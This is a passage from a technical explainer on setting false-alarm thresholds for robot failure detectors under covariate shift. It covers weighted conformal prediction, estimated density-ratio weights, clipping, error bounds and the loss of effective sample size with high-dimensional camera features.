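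If X includes anything that happens after the start of a rollout, developers have to run the policy in the new scenes before the detector has a valid threshold there, so someone has to stand by and watch. That person can also record which attempts succeed, and with enough successes the developers can calibrate directly, without weights. Estimating the weights from unlabeled rollouts therefore makes sense mainly when the rollouts already exist, for example in the logs of robots that have worked in the new scenes without anyone recording the outcomes.

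### Keeping calibration rollouts out of the fit

The proof of the false-alarm bound assumes that the weight function was chosen without using the calibration rollouts. This assumption fails if the classifier was trained on those rollouts. A flexible classifier memorizes some of its training photographs and overestimates the probability that they come from the source scenes, but memorization does not affect its estimate for a new photograph.

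Suppose the new scenes are exactly like the source scenes, so all weights should be 1, and there are 50 calibration rollouts. The new rollout's share of the total weight is 1/51, or 2%, and the threshold at α = 0.05 is finite. But if the classifier has memorized the calibration photographs and outputs 0.2 for each, their weights drop to 0.25, while a new photograph still gets 0.5 and therefore a weight of 1. The new rollout's share is then 1/13.5, or 7.4%, which exceeds α, so the threshold is infinite and the detector cannot raise an alarm.

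**Sample splitting** avoids this by training the classifier on other scenes, as in step 3. Lou and Luo also keep the new cases on which they evaluate the threshold out of the classifier's training data. Tibshirani and colleagues did not split the data in the airfoil experiment and still reached their target coverage.

Pournaderi explains why reuse can be harmless, or even helpful. Suppose a calibration set of 100 rollouts happens to include 15 cluttered tables instead of the expected 10, and the robot succeeds equally often on cluttered and uncluttered tables. With the true weights of 6 for cluttered tables and 0.44 for the others, cluttered tables get about 70% of the total weight, though they are only 60% of the new scenes. If the developers compute the weights from the same 100 rollouts, the weight for cluttered tables becomes 0.6/0.15 = 4, which corrects for the extra cluttered tables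 in the sample and gives them exactly 60% of the total weight.

In Pournaderi's example of a normal distribution whose mean shifts, the realized error rate varies less with weights estimated from reused data than with the true weights when the new covariates outnumber the calibration points. The proof covers models with a fixed number of parameters, such as logistic regression on bounded features, and holds in the limit of large samples. A finite-sample guarantee of this kind is an open problem, so the theory is far from covering a neural network and 30 rollouts.

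**Cross-fitting** is a compromise that lets every rollout count towards the threshold. The developers divide the source scenes into, say, five groups. For each group, they train a classifier on the other four groups and the new photographs, then use it to weight the held-out group's calibration rollouts. They scale each classifier's weights to average 1 over source photographs, pool the five groups, and give a new rollout the average of its five weights. No classifier is trained on the rollouts it weights, which removes the memorization problem. But each rollout is used to train four of the five classifiers, so the weights still depend on the calibration set and the exact bound does not apply.

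A stricter version computes a separate threshold from each of the five groups and raises an alarm only if the score exceeds at least three of them. If each threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most 3%, a successful rollout exceeds at most 0.15 thresholds on average, so it can exceed three or more at most 5% of the time. Even with equal weights, each group then needs at least 33 successful rollouts, or 165 in all. With only tens of rollouts, using extra source photographs is a better way to avoid reuse.

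Developers can also measure how much the estimated weights add to the uncertainty. They resample the calibration rollouts and the photographs with replacement, refit the classifier, recompute the threshold and repeat. Pournaderi proves that with large samples this bootstrap reproduces the variation, while a bootstrap that keeps the weights fixed misses the part that comes from estimating them. For a robot, developers should resample whole scenes.

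### Clipping and regularization

**Clipping** replaces values beyond a limit with the limit, and can be applied to the classifier's probabilities. Mittal and Gupta keep the probability h between 0.05 and 0.95, which keeps the weights between 1/19 and 19 when the two classes have equal numbers of examples. Tibshirani and colleagues used limits of 0.01 and 0.99 for their random forests, which had output a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, in about 2% of cases.

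One can also cap the weights directly, by replacing each weight w with the smaller of w and a cap B. Since correct weights average 1 over the source scenes, one minus the average of the capped weights is the share of the new scenes' probability that the cap removes. With weights of 0.44 on nine tenths of the source tables and 6 on the rest, a cap of 3 lowers the average to 0.7 and removes 30%. Wang and Goel correct for this by subtracting the removed share from α before computing the threshold. At α = 0.05, the result is positive only if the cap is above 5.5, so the cap can lower the weight of 6 only slightly. A cap suits shifts in which the extreme weights belong to a tiny part of the new scenes.

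Wang and Goel also put the cap inside the least-squares fit, so the method considers only ratios that never exceed B. They prove that the best such ratio is the true one cut off at B, and that finding it takes less data than an uncapped fit. However, the capped problem is no longer convex even for simple models, so the search can get stuck at a poor solution. They choose B by adding a penalty that grows with B to the training loss and picking the cap with the lowest total. They advise against ordinary cross-validation, which compares candidates on held-out data, because the squared weights in the loss make its results unstable.

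Regularization changes the fit rather than the fitted weights. In logistic regression, a penalty on the feature coefficients, but not on the constant term, flattens the ratio. As the penalty grows, all weights approach 1 and the threshold returns to the unweighted one. In uLSIF, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. In the example of plain and cluttered tables, λ = 0.1 gives weights of 0.43 and 1.54, so a cluttered rollout counts 3.5 times as much as a plain one, compared with four times without the penalty. As λ grows, this factor approaches 2 rather than 1, so a strongly penalized uLSIF fit doesn't reduce to the unweighted method.

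*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks* mentions two further options. A relative ratio divides q by a mixture of q and p, which keeps the ratio below a known maximum. Telescoping estimation handles distributions that are very far apart by multiplying the ratios between a series of intermediate distributions.

### Results with pretrained image features

Wang and Goel ran the test closest to a camera-based failure detector. The task was to name the species in photographs from wildlife cameras around the world, with a target of 80% coverage. In each of 30 trials, they drew 20 source and 20 new camera locations and fitted the ratio as a single linear layer on top of a pretrained image network. Average coverage was well below 80% without weights and close to 80% with weights from either plain least-squares fitting or their clipped version. Coverage varied less between trials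 with the clipped version. They measured coverage on held-out photographs from the same 20 new locations that had supplied the unlabeled ones, as if a company had photographed every kitchen it will serve. The test therefore does not show how well the weights would work in a location that supplied no unlabeled photographs.

Lou and Luo estimated weights from embeddings of satellite images, which they used to predict household wealth in nine countries absent from the calibration data. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10%. The error rate exceeded this target in 26 to 29% of 747 trials without weights and in 18.7% with a standard weighted rule. The weights made only a modest difference to the average error rate, which was 8.5 to 8.8% without them and 8.3% with them. A stricter rule, which Lou and Luo designed to meet the target for 95% of calibration sets, exceeded 10% in 1.6% of trials,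 but its prediction intervals were about 12% longer than the unweighted ones.

The effective sample sizes in these trials were about 120 to 600, and Lou and Luo had screened out trials with poor overlap. Robot studies rarely have that much data. In a simulated task with 10 calibration points, an effective sample size of about 7 and a target error rate of 40%, no threshold met the stricter rule in 93% of trials.

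## How errors in the weights become false alarms

The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues assumes that the developers know the true weights, but in a new kitchen they only have estimates. Errors in the estimates raise the false-alarm bound from α to at most α plus the total variation distance between the distribution of real new scenes and the distribution that the estimated weights describe. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

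### Exact weights for slightly different scenes

In the tidy-and-cluttered example, 10% of the source tables and 60% of the new ones are cluttered, so the true weights are 0.44 for tidy tables and 6 for cluttered ones. Suppose the developers estimate 0.5 and 5.5 instead, and the robot succeeds equally often on both kinds of table. Multiplying each source share by its estimated weight gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% tidy tables and 0.1 × 5.5 = 55% cluttered ones. The estimates would therefore be exactly right for a company where 55% of the kitchen tables are cluttered.

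Any estimate can be read the same way. Let ŵ be the estimated weight function, scaled to average 1 over successful source rollouts. This scaling doesn't change the threshold. Multiplying the source probability p(x) by ŵ(x) gives a proper distribution q̂(x), called the implied scenes. The estimate ŵ is the exact likelihood ratio of the implied scenes to the source scenes. If the developers fitted ŵ without using the calibration rollouts, the false-alarm bound follows in four steps.

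1. If the new rollout came from the implied scenes, the theorem for known weights would apply in full, and a successful rollout would set off an alarm with probability at most α.
2. Once the calibration rollouts are fixed, so is the threshold for every X. A false alarm is then a fixed set of combinations of X and peak score. The real new scenes and the implied scenes give this set probabilities that differ by at most the total variation distance between them.
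3. Under covariate shift, peak scores given X have the same distribution in both. The distance between the two distributions of X and peak score together is therefore the same as the distance between the distributions of X alone.
4. Averaging over all calibration sets gives

false-alarm rate ≤ α + TV(q, q̂), where TV(q, q̂) = ½ · E_source |ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

In the example, the distance is ½ × (0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.05, which equals the difference between the 60% and 55% shares of cluttered tables. With α = 0.10, the false-alarm rate is at most 15%.

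The result comes from medical statistics. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, wanted to predict how patients would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. Patients who get a drug differ from those who don't, so Lei and Candès weighted each treated patient by one over the estimated chance of treatment given that patient's characteristics. They proved that errors in these estimates lower coverage by at most half the average absolute weight error, which is the total variation distance above. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) restates the result, and Mittal and Gupta apply it to predictions about a robot. Mittal and Gupta's simplest version skips the scaling and drops the factor of one half, which can make the bound very loose. For example, if every estimated weight is twice the true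 one, the threshold is exactly right, but the average error is 1, so the bound is useless.

Lei and Candès also prove that if scores have no ties and the weights don't vary too much, the false-alarm rate is at least α minus the same distance, minus a term that shrinks as the calibration set grows. With a large calibration set, the rate in the example would be between about 5% and 15%.

The distance doesn't depend on the number of calibration rollouts, so only better weights can reduce it. In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, Choi (2026) separates the two sources of error for a related correction that also allows the distribution of outcomes given the inputs to change. For Gaussian models, Choi derives the coverage that remains when the calibration set grows without limit but the unlabeled sample from the new population stays finite. No method can remove the problem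 entirely. Lou and Luo cite a 2023 proof by Hongxiang Qiu and colleagues that prediction sets with a finite-sample guarantee under an unknown shift are necessarily uninformative, which for a detector would mean useless thresholds.

### Why most weight errors cost less than the bound

The bound covers the worst case, in which the false alarms fall exactly where the estimated weights are too low. In the example, only successes on cluttered tables cross the threshold. They make up 55% of successes in the implied scenes, so a 10% false alarm rate there means that 18.2% of them cross it (0.10/0.55). In the real new scenes they make up 60% of successes, so the false alarm rate is 0.6 × 18.2% = 10.9%, far below 15%.

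An example in which the false alarm rate reaches 15% is somewhat contrived. Suppose that 5% of the new tables are glass, and the classifier gives them a weight of zero and spreads the missing 5% over ordinary tables. Another 10% of the tables are in dim rooms, and their weights are correct. If every success on a glass table or in a dim room sets off an alarm, and no other success does, the false alarm rate calculated from the weights is 10%, but the real rate is 15%.

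A second bound is often tighter. If the true weight is never more than r times the estimated one, with both scaled to average 1, no event can be more than r times as likely in the real new scenes as in those implied by the estimated weights, so the false-alarm rate is at most r·α. In the example, r is 6/5.5 = 1.09, which gives 10.9% again. At α = 0.01, this bound is 1.1%, while adding the distance to α gives 6%. But this bound gives no limit for the glass tables, where the estimated weight is zero and r is infinite.

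Errors can also make the false alarm rate lower than intended. If the developers had overestimated clutter at 65% of tables, 15.4% of successes on cluttered tables would cross the threshold, and the real false alarm rate would be 9.2%. The rate rises above the target when the weights are too low for conditions in which successful rollouts score high.

Lou and Luo prove a version of the bound that takes the scores into account. Its main error term is the average absolute weight error multiplied by half the largest difference between any two conditions' false-alarm rates at the same threshold. In the example, this is 0.10 × ½ × 18.2%, or 0.9 percentage points, which equals the excess calculated above. Lou and Luo also construct a case with two conditions to show that this term cannot be improved in general.

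The theorem has to allow for the threshold at which the conditions differ most. At a lower threshold, every successful rollout on a cluttered table might cross it while none on a tidy table did, and the product would return to 5 points. The term is small at every threshold only if the scores of successful rollouts behave similarly in all conditions. A failure score that ignores harmless clutter therefore also protects the detector against bad weights. Developers can check the calibration rollouts for differences in scores between conditions, but they can't measure the weight error without knowing the true weights.

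### A bound from the domain classifier's loss

Mittal and Gupta replace the unknown weight error with a measure of how well the domain classifier performs. Its log loss is the average of −log(the probability that it gave to the correct label, source or new). Even a perfect classifier has some loss, because a tidy table can come from either place. The excess loss Δ is the difference between the classifier's loss and that of a perfect one. If the classifier's output h stays between γ and 1 − γ, and a share ρ of its training photographs comes from new scenes, then

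E_source |ŵ(X) − w(X)| ≤ (1/(ργ)) · √(Δ/2).

The derivation starts by converting h into odds. If η is the perfect output for a photograph, the error in the odds is |η − h| / ((1 − η)(1 − h)). Averaging over source scenes, rather than over the mixture of source and new photographs, multiplies this by 1 − η, which cancels the same factor in the denominator. The average weight error is therefore exactly 1/ρ times the mixture average of |η − h|/(1 − h). Since 1 − h is at least γ, this is at most 1/(ργ) times the mixture average of |η − h|, which Pinsker's inequality limits to √(Δ/2). Mittal and Gupta checked the algebra of this argument in the proof assistant Lean for distributions with finitely many values, taking the weighted conformal theorem itself as given.

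This bound is much too loose for setting a threshold. Suppose that a perfect classifier would output 0.51 for half the photographs and 0.49 for the other half, but the trained one always outputs 0.50. With ρ = 1/2, its excess loss is about 0.0002. If γ = 0.05, the bound allows 40 percentage points of extra false alarms, while the actual total variation distance is 2 points. Of this 20-fold gap, a factor of 10 comes from replacing 1 − h, which is 0.5 for every photograph, by 0.05, and a factor of 2 comes from using the version without scaled weights.

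Developers also can't observe the excess loss directly, because they don't know how well a perfect classifier would do. Mittal and Gupta suggest a limit on it based on the number of photographs, assuming the perfect classifier is among the candidates being compared. With 1,000 candidates, γ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a penalty of at most 5 points would take about 20 trillion photographs. The result is useful mainly because it shows that ordinary classifier training, which reduces log loss, also reduces the worst possible harm from the weights.

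Two sets of kitchens can need different weights even when their photographs' features lie very close together, so the distance between features isn't a reliable substitute for total variation distance. Mittal and Gupta give an example in which a line is cut into thin cells, and one distribution makes alternate cells 10% more and 10% less likely than the other does. As the cells get thinner, probability has to move over ever shorter distances to turn one distribution into the other, but the total variation distance stays at 5%.

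### The test on a Franka arm

Mittal and Gupta also tested estimated weights on recordings from a real Franka robot arm, in the experiment with 192 single steps mentioned earlier. They checked whether prediction sets contain what the robot's camera records next, rather than testing failure alarms, so a missed outcome is the counterpart of a false alarm. Because the true weights are known, the bound can be compared with the actual results.

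The set had 43 steps of folding, 74 of picking and 75 of pushing. Mittal and Gupta used an existing world model without retraining it. The model predicts numerical features of the next frame instead of pixels, and the score was the root-mean-square error of these predictions, which ranged from 0.376 to 1.458.

To create a shift, they ranked the steps by how far the arm moved and scaled the ranks g to run from −1 to 1. They drew calibration steps with probability proportional to e^(−λg) and test steps with probability proportional to e^(λg). At λ = 0, the two sets have the same mix of movements. At λ = 1.5, the largest movement is 20 times as likely in the test set as in the calibration set, and the smallest is one-twentieth as likely. Prediction error tended to rise with rank (correlation 0.80), so the test set was harder to predict.

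Mittal and Gupta ran 50 repetitions, each with 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws. They estimated the weights from g alone, using a logistic regression fitted to separate draws. They compared no weights, the true weights, the learned weights, and the learned weights capped at 5. The table gives the coverage for a 90% target, and distance means the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions.

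| Shift λ | Distance | No weights | True weights | Learned weights | Learned, capped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The learned weights did almost exactly as well as the true ones, and the distance between the real and implied test distributions was only 0.7 to 0.9%. The total variation bound therefore guaranteed coverage of at least 89.1% at every shift, and measured coverage always exceeded this. The bound from the classifier's loss guaranteed only 66.5 to 72.4%, although the excess loss was below 0.0001.

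As the effective sample size fell, the average threshold with the learned weights rose from 1.18 to 1.28, so the prediction sets became larger. Results also varied more between repetitions.

Capping the weights raised the effective sample size at the strongest shift from 73 to 125, which would usually count as an improvement. But it also raised the distance from 0.9% to 18.7%, and coverage at the 90% target fell to 83.8%. That is an error rate of 16.2%, below the 28.7% the bound allows. At the 95% target, capping lowered coverage from 96.1% to 92.5%.

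This happened because the large weights belonged to a large part of the test set. According to the published formula, about half of the test steps had true weights above 5, and the cap removed about 26% of the test distribution's probability. Wang and Goel's correction subtracts the removed share from α, so it can't repair this at α = 0.10, where the result would be negative. At λ = 1, where fewer steps had such weights, the cap lowered coverage by only one percentage point and left it above the target. A robot developer can't tell which of these cases applies from the effective sample size alone.

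The calibration set, at 500 steps, was also much larger than a robot study usually has, and no threshold was infinite. Lee and Har's study had 50 successes per group. With 50 calibration steps and α = 0.05, the limit from the earlier table is 2.63 times the average weight, and any test step with a larger weight gets an infinite threshold. At the strongest shift, roughly two thirds of the test steps would exceed this limit, and a detector under these conditions could not raise an alarm on any of them.

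The task was also easier than weighting a failure detector, because one known number determined the weights, whereas a detector's developers have to find out which conditions matter. Mittal and Gupta list the controlled shift, the fixed set of steps and the one-step guarantee as limitations. They computed the excess loss by summing over all 192 steps, which would be impossible for all possible kitchens.

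### What one calibration set can guarantee

Like the bound for known weights, the total variation bound limits the false alarm rate averaged over calibration sets, so the rate for any one set can be higher. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) compared weighted intervals on shifted data with ordinary intervals on unshifted data, using four public datasets on subjects such as wine quality and concrete strength. Both kinds of interval had a target of 80% coverage, but the coverage of the weighted intervals varied more between training sets and was more often extreme.

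They prove a limit for the case in which the developers know the weights and no weight exceeds B. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m calibration rollouts,

false-alarm rate ≤ α + (√(2B · log(4/δ)) + 2C) · √(B/m),

where C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. The excess shrinks with the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Doubling the largest weight also takes about four times as many, as long as the term with C is small.

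In the tidy-and-cluttered example, B is 6, and keeping the excess below 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 126,000 successful rollouts, even with C set to zero. Pournaderi's sharper bound from 2026 needed only 1,100 rollouts for weights of up to 4, but that is still many more than most real-robot studies collect. If only the average squared weight is bounded, Pournaderi and Xiang's limit grows with 1/δ instead of the logarithm of 1/δ, so high confidence requires even more rollouts.

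The theorem also extends to estimated weights. Step 2 of the earlier proof holds for each calibration set separately, so developers can apply the limit to the implied scenes, with B as the largest scaled estimated weight, and then add the total variation distance. The result covers both random error from the calibration draw and error in the weights, but more rollouts reduce only the random error.

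### A Bayesian version

Lou and Luo's stricter rule is designed for a single calibration set. It finds the false-alarm rates that are plausible for each threshold, given the available rollouts. Applying it to a failure detector takes five steps.

1. For each calibration rollout, draw a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and multiply it by the rollout's weight.
2. Do the same for one unseen rollout, using the average weight in the new scenes, and count it as a false alarm at every threshold.
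3. Divide all the products by their sum. For each candidate threshold, add up the shares of the rollouts with peaks above it and the share of the unseen rollout. The sum is one plausible false-alarm rate.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Choose the smallest threshold for which at least 95% of the plausible rates are no higher than α. If the weighted quantile of the calibration peaks is higher, use that instead.

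The random numbers represent uncertainty about how common each kind of rollout is, given that the developers saw only N rollouts. When one rollout has a large weight, its random number changes the total a lot, which widens the range of plausible rates.

In a simulated regression problem with 200 calibration points and 10,000 trials, Lou and Luo shifted the test data towards the noisier cases. The target was an error rate of at most 10% in 95% of trials. A Bayesian rule without weights had an error rate above 10% in 92.3% of trials. The standard weighted rule had a mean error rate of 9.5%, but exceeded 10% in 42.8% of trials. The weighted Bayesian rule exceeded 10% in 5.0% of trials, and in 6.7% with the true weights. The weighted Bayesian rule's intervals were 22% longer than those of the standard weighted rule.

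More calibration data made the unweighted Bayesian rule worse. In a simulated classification problem with a 40% target, it exceeded the target in 28.2% of trials with 10 calibration points and in every trial with 250, because the larger sample narrowed its estimate around the wrong rate. The weighted Bayesian rule exceeded the target in 7.9% of trials with 250 points.

The Bayesian rule requires more successful rollouts to give a finite threshold. At α = 0.05 and 95% credibility, it requires at least 59 without weights, compared with 19 for the standard rule. In the tidy-and-cluttered example, it requires about 220, compared with 114 for the standard weighted rule.

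The rule also takes the weights as given. If they are wrong, Lou and Luo write, the result is "a faithful posterior for the wrong population", where the posterior is the collection of plausible rates. The product of weight error and score differences still adds to the false-alarm rate, and the spread in step 4 doesn't widen to reflect it. Lou and Luo propose treating the weights as uncertain too, but leave that to future work.

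### Setting a threshold for each condition

Lei and Candès offer another kind of protection, a method they call doubly robust. Its coverage is approximately right if either the weight function or the model of how the outcome varies with X is accurately estimated. The method uses this model to make the prediction interval wider where outcomes are less predictable.

For a failure detector, the developers would train a model on successful rollouts to estimate the 95th percentile of the peak score for each X, for instance 6 on tidy tables and 9 on cluttered ones. They would then subtract the estimated percentile from the peak score of each calibration rollout and compute a weighted threshold on these differences. The detector would raise an alarm when the score exceeds the estimated percentile plus this threshold.

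If the percentiles are accurate, about 5% of the differences in every condition are above zero. Any set of weights, even a bad one, then gives a correction close to zero. The false-alarm rate is also close to 5% on tidy and cluttered tables separately, which weights alone don't ensure. If the percentiles are wrong but the weights are right, the correction keeps the false-alarm rate close to 5% on average over the new scenes. If both are wrong, the rate may not be close to 5%.

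Lei and Candès tested the approach on simulated data with 1,000 patients, 10 or 100 characteristics per patient, and a 95% target. They estimated the weights with one machine-learning method and the percentiles with three. Coverage was almost exactly 95% in all eight settings with every percentile method. Every patient had a 25 to 50% chance of treatment, so overlap was good and the largest weight was only twice the smallest.

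With accurate percentiles, the guarantee holds only approximately, and it improves slowly with more data. In the simplest case that Lei and Candès consider, the shortfall is an unspecified constant times the sum of the percentile error and (log n / n)^(1/3), where n is the number of calibration points. The second term is 0.36 for 100 points and still 0.10 for 10,000. The total variation bound for accurate weights, however, holds at any sample size. The percentile model also needs its own successful rollouts from the source scenes. Lei and Candès used 75% of their data for training. With the same split, a robot study with 40 successes would have 10 left for calibration, too few for a finite threshold at α = 0.05 even with equal weights.

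## Camera images and the loss of overlap

In Mittal and Gupta's test on the Franka arm, one known number determined the weights, and logistic regression recovered them almost exactly. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and even an embedding of it has several hundred numbers. Many of these values differ between two rooms for reasons unrelated to the robot's task. Weights based on all of them become so uneven that the threshold depends on a few calibration rollouts or becomes infinite. This happens even if the developers know the weights exactly.

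### When the classifier recognizes the room

If every source kitchen has white tiles behind the worktop and every new kitchen has patterned wallpaper, a domain classifier can tell them apart from the wall alone. Its output h approaches 0 for source photographs and 1 for new ones, so the weights of the calibration rollouts approach zero and the weight of the new rollout approaches infinity. The new rollout then holds nearly all of the total weight, so the threshold is infinite.

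Clipping doesn't solve this problem. If the developers keep h between 0.05 and 0.95, as Mittal and Gupta do, and have equal numbers of source and new photographs, every calibration rollout gets a weight of 1/19 and the new one gets 19. At α = 0.05, a finite threshold then requires at least 6,859 calibration rollouts. Leaving the new rollout's weight out of the total makes the threshold finite, but it is then practically the same as the unweighted threshold, because the calibration rollouts all have equal weights.

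A classifier can separate two groups of photographs even when both come from the same kitchens. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can split any 513 points into two groups, however they are labeled, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. With 400 photographs and 512-dimensional embeddings, logistic regression without a penalty can therefore separate its training photographs perfectly. Its coefficients then grow without limit, because scaling them up always lowers the loss. If the classifier does no better than chance on photographs from held-out scenes, it has memorized its training set, but if it still separates them almost perfectly, the rooms really do look different.

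*KMM-CP* (2026) proves that where source data are scarce and new data are common, even a small error in the classifier's output can make a few source photographs dominate every weighted average.

### What a shift in many features costs

The loss is easiest to compute for Gaussian features. Suppose that the image features are independent in the source scenes, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the new scenes, the mean of feature j moves to δ_j and the variance stays at 1. Let d be the squared distance between the two sets of means, δ_1² + … + δ_n². Dividing the two densities gives the weight

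w(x) = exp(δ_1·x_1 + … + δ_n·x_n − d/2).

For a large calibration set, the effective sample size divided by N approaches the squared average of w over the average of w². The average of w over the source scenes is 1. The sum δ_1·x_1 + … + δ_n·x_n is Gaussian there, with mean 0 and variance d, so the exponential of twice that sum averages exp(2d). This gives

E_source[w²] = exp(−d) · exp(2d) = exp(d),

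and the effective share of the calibration rollouts is exp(−d).

With 100 features that each shift by 0.2, d is 4 and the share is 1.8%, so 500 rollouts are equivalent to about 9. With 512 features that each shift by 0.1, d is 5.12 and 500 rollouts are equivalent to about 3. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is hard to notice in any one feature, since the two distributions differ by only 4% in total variation, but the loss adds up over many features.

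The same distance determines how well a classifier can separate the two groups. With equal numbers of photographs in each group, the best possible accuracy is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below √d/2.

| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | d | Effective share | 500 rollouts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.26 | 77% | 387 |
| 70% | 1.10 | 33% | 166 |
| 80% | 2.83 | 5.9% | 29 |
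| 84% | 4.00 | 1.8% | 9 |
| 90% | 6.57 | 0.14% | about 1 |

When a classifier can tell calibration photographs from new-scene photographs with only 80% accuracy, the calibration set has already lost 94% of its effective sample size. Developers who compute the effective sample size from their own 500 weights will often get a higher number than the one in the table, because a sample of 500 rarely includes the rollouts that contribute most to the average of w². At d = 4, those rollouts lie about four standard deviations from the source mean.

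Infinite thresholds are also common at these distances. In the new scenes, the logarithm of the weight is Gaussian with mean d/2 and variance d. If the calibration weights average 1 and α is 0.05, about a quarter of new scenes have an infinite threshold at d = 4 with 500 calibration rollouts, and about 70% do with 50 rollouts. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) reports infinite prediction sets for 37.8% of test points in a simulation with 500 calibration points, a 90% target and an average squared weight of about 500. The Gaussian calculation for a shift of that size gives about 36%.

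The features of a real embedding are correlated, which can make the loss much smaller or somewhat larger. Suppose every pair of the 512 features has a correlation of 0.1. If all the features shift by 0.1 in the same direction, they mostly repeat the same information. The distance d, which now accounts for the correlations, falls to about 0.1, and the calibration set keeps 91% of its value. If half of the features shift up and half shift down, d rises to 5.7 and 500 rollouts are worth fewer than two. Developers therefore can't calculate the loss from the average differences alone.

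A change in spread also makes the calibration set less useful. If the means stay the same but each of 100 independent features has a standard deviation 10% larger in the new scenes, the calibration set is only about as useful as one a tenth its size. Once a single feature's standard deviation is more than 1.41 times as large, the average squared weight is infinite. Pournaderi shows, under a further condition on how the scores relate to the largest weights, that the error in the realized rate then shrinks more slowly than usual and is skewed. When the standard deviation is 1.73 times as large, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes eight times as many rollouts instead of the usual four.

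Statisticians face the same problem when they compare treated and untreated patients. They often assume strict overlap, meaning that every patient's probability of treatment stays at least a fixed margin away from 0 and 1. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove that, under this assumption, the difference between the two groups' means, averaged over the covariates, must shrink as the number of covariates grows. In the Gaussian example, keeping half of the calibration set's effective sample size allows a shift of 0.26 per feature with 10 features, 0.08 with 100 and 0.04 with 512.

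The two Gaussian distributions overlap everywhere, so the theorem for weighted thresholds holds in all these examples. However, meeting the theorem's overlap requirement doesn't mean that the detector can raise alarms. Pournaderi proves that, for a fixed score, every threshold rule has an error of this order on some problem, so choosing the threshold differently can't always recover the loss. A particular detector can do better if its scores behave similarly across the features that shifted.

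### Rare conditions, unseen conditions and harmless changes

A classifier output close to 1 produces an extreme weight. It can mean that a condition is rare in the source scenes, that it never occurs there, or that the photograph differs in a way that doesn't affect the detector, and each case calls for a different response.

With enough calibration rollouts, weights can handle rare conditions, such as a cluttered table with a weight of 6. But Wang and Goel construct a case where weighting does more harm than good. In a kitchen version of it, 98% of the new kitchens come from the same mix as the source kitchens, and the other 2% are of a type that makes up 0.01% of the source mix. That type has a weight of about 201, so a finite threshold for it at α = 0.05 requires about 3,800 calibration rollouts. Without weights, the bound on the false-alarm rate would rise only from 5% to 7%, because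 the two mixes differ by only 2% in total variation.

Conditions that never occur in the source scenes, like the green towel in the spill task, have no finite weight. Source data can't fully distinguish them from conditions that are only rare. If none of 100 source photographs contains a green towel, green towels may still appear in as many as 3% of source scenes, at 95% confidence. If 30% of the new scenes have one, the weight is at least 10 and has no upper limit.

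Developers who want alarms in unseen conditions have to accept a weaker false-alarm guarantee. Suppose a share ε of the successful rollouts in the new scenes comes from unseen conditions, and the detector uses any finite threshold there and correct weights elsewhere. The false-alarm rate is then at most (1 − ε)·α + ε, which is 14.5% for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

No method can avoid this without extra assumptions. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves that if a classification procedure has no labels from the new domain but must be valid for every possible relation between images and labels, its prediction sets must contain almost all labels in the worst case. The same reasoning applies to a failure detector. If successful rollouts in an unseen scene could have any peak score, a rule that keeps false alarms at or below 5% in every such case can't flag more than 5% of the rollouts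 there, including the failed ones.

Weighting wastes the most calibration data when a visual change has no effect on the outcome. In an example from Pournaderi, the outcome depends only on the first of two features, and only the second shifts, by 2.5 standard deviations. Weighting on both features reduces the effective sample size to 0.2% of the calibration set, so 500 points are equivalent to about one. If the second feature is dropped, the calibration and test data have the same distribution, so the developers can use all 500 points without weights.

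As with towel color, whether new wallpaper is harmless depends on the detector. Developers can test this easily by hanging different posters behind the robot in the source scenes and comparing the peak scores of successful rollouts. If the scores change, X should include the wall, and the source scenes need more variety. Otherwise, developers can leave the wall out of X, although the test covers only the posters they tried.

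### Weighting on fewer features

The simplest remedy is to compute the weights from a few scene descriptors instead of the image. The ancestry argument of Tibshirani and colleagues supports this only if images with the same descriptors have the same distribution in the calibration scenes and the new ones. New wallpaper breaks that condition even if it doesn't affect whether the robot fails. However, it is enough for the conformal score to have the same distribution given the descriptors, even if the images differ.

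Pournaderi studies what happens when this weaker condition fails. His method, sketched calibration, replaces the covariate X with a compressed version Z = T(X), called a sketch, such as a few descriptors or a projection of an embedding. Developers have to choose T without using the calibration data. Like merging conditions, compression never lowers the effective sample size of a large calibration set. But it can weaken the guarantee, because rollouts with the same Z may have different score distributions in the source and new scenes. Pournaderi calls this difference leakage, measures it as an average total variation distance, and proves that coverage is at least the target minus the leakage.

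A discarded feature causes leakage only if, among rollouts with the same Z, its distribution shifted and it affects the outcome. The sketch therefore avoids leakage if it keeps every feature that affects the outcome or every feature whose distribution shifted.

An adaptation of Pournaderi's two-point example shows how leaving a feature out of X can raise the false-alarm rate. Half of the source kitchens have matt worktops, where successful rollouts have an average peak score of 0, and half have glossy ones, where the average is 3. The standard deviation is 1 in both. All the new kitchens have glossy worktops. If X includes gloss, matt rollouts get a weight of 0 and glossy ones a weight of 2, and with many rollouts the threshold at α = 0.05 is about 4.64. If X omits gloss, the source and new scenes look identical, so every weight is 1, the threshold falls to 4.28, and the false-alarm rate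 is 10%. With gloss still omitted, the rate would be about 49% if only one source kitchen in ten had been glossy. Weighting on the remaining features can't correct this, because their distribution is the same in the source and new kitchens.

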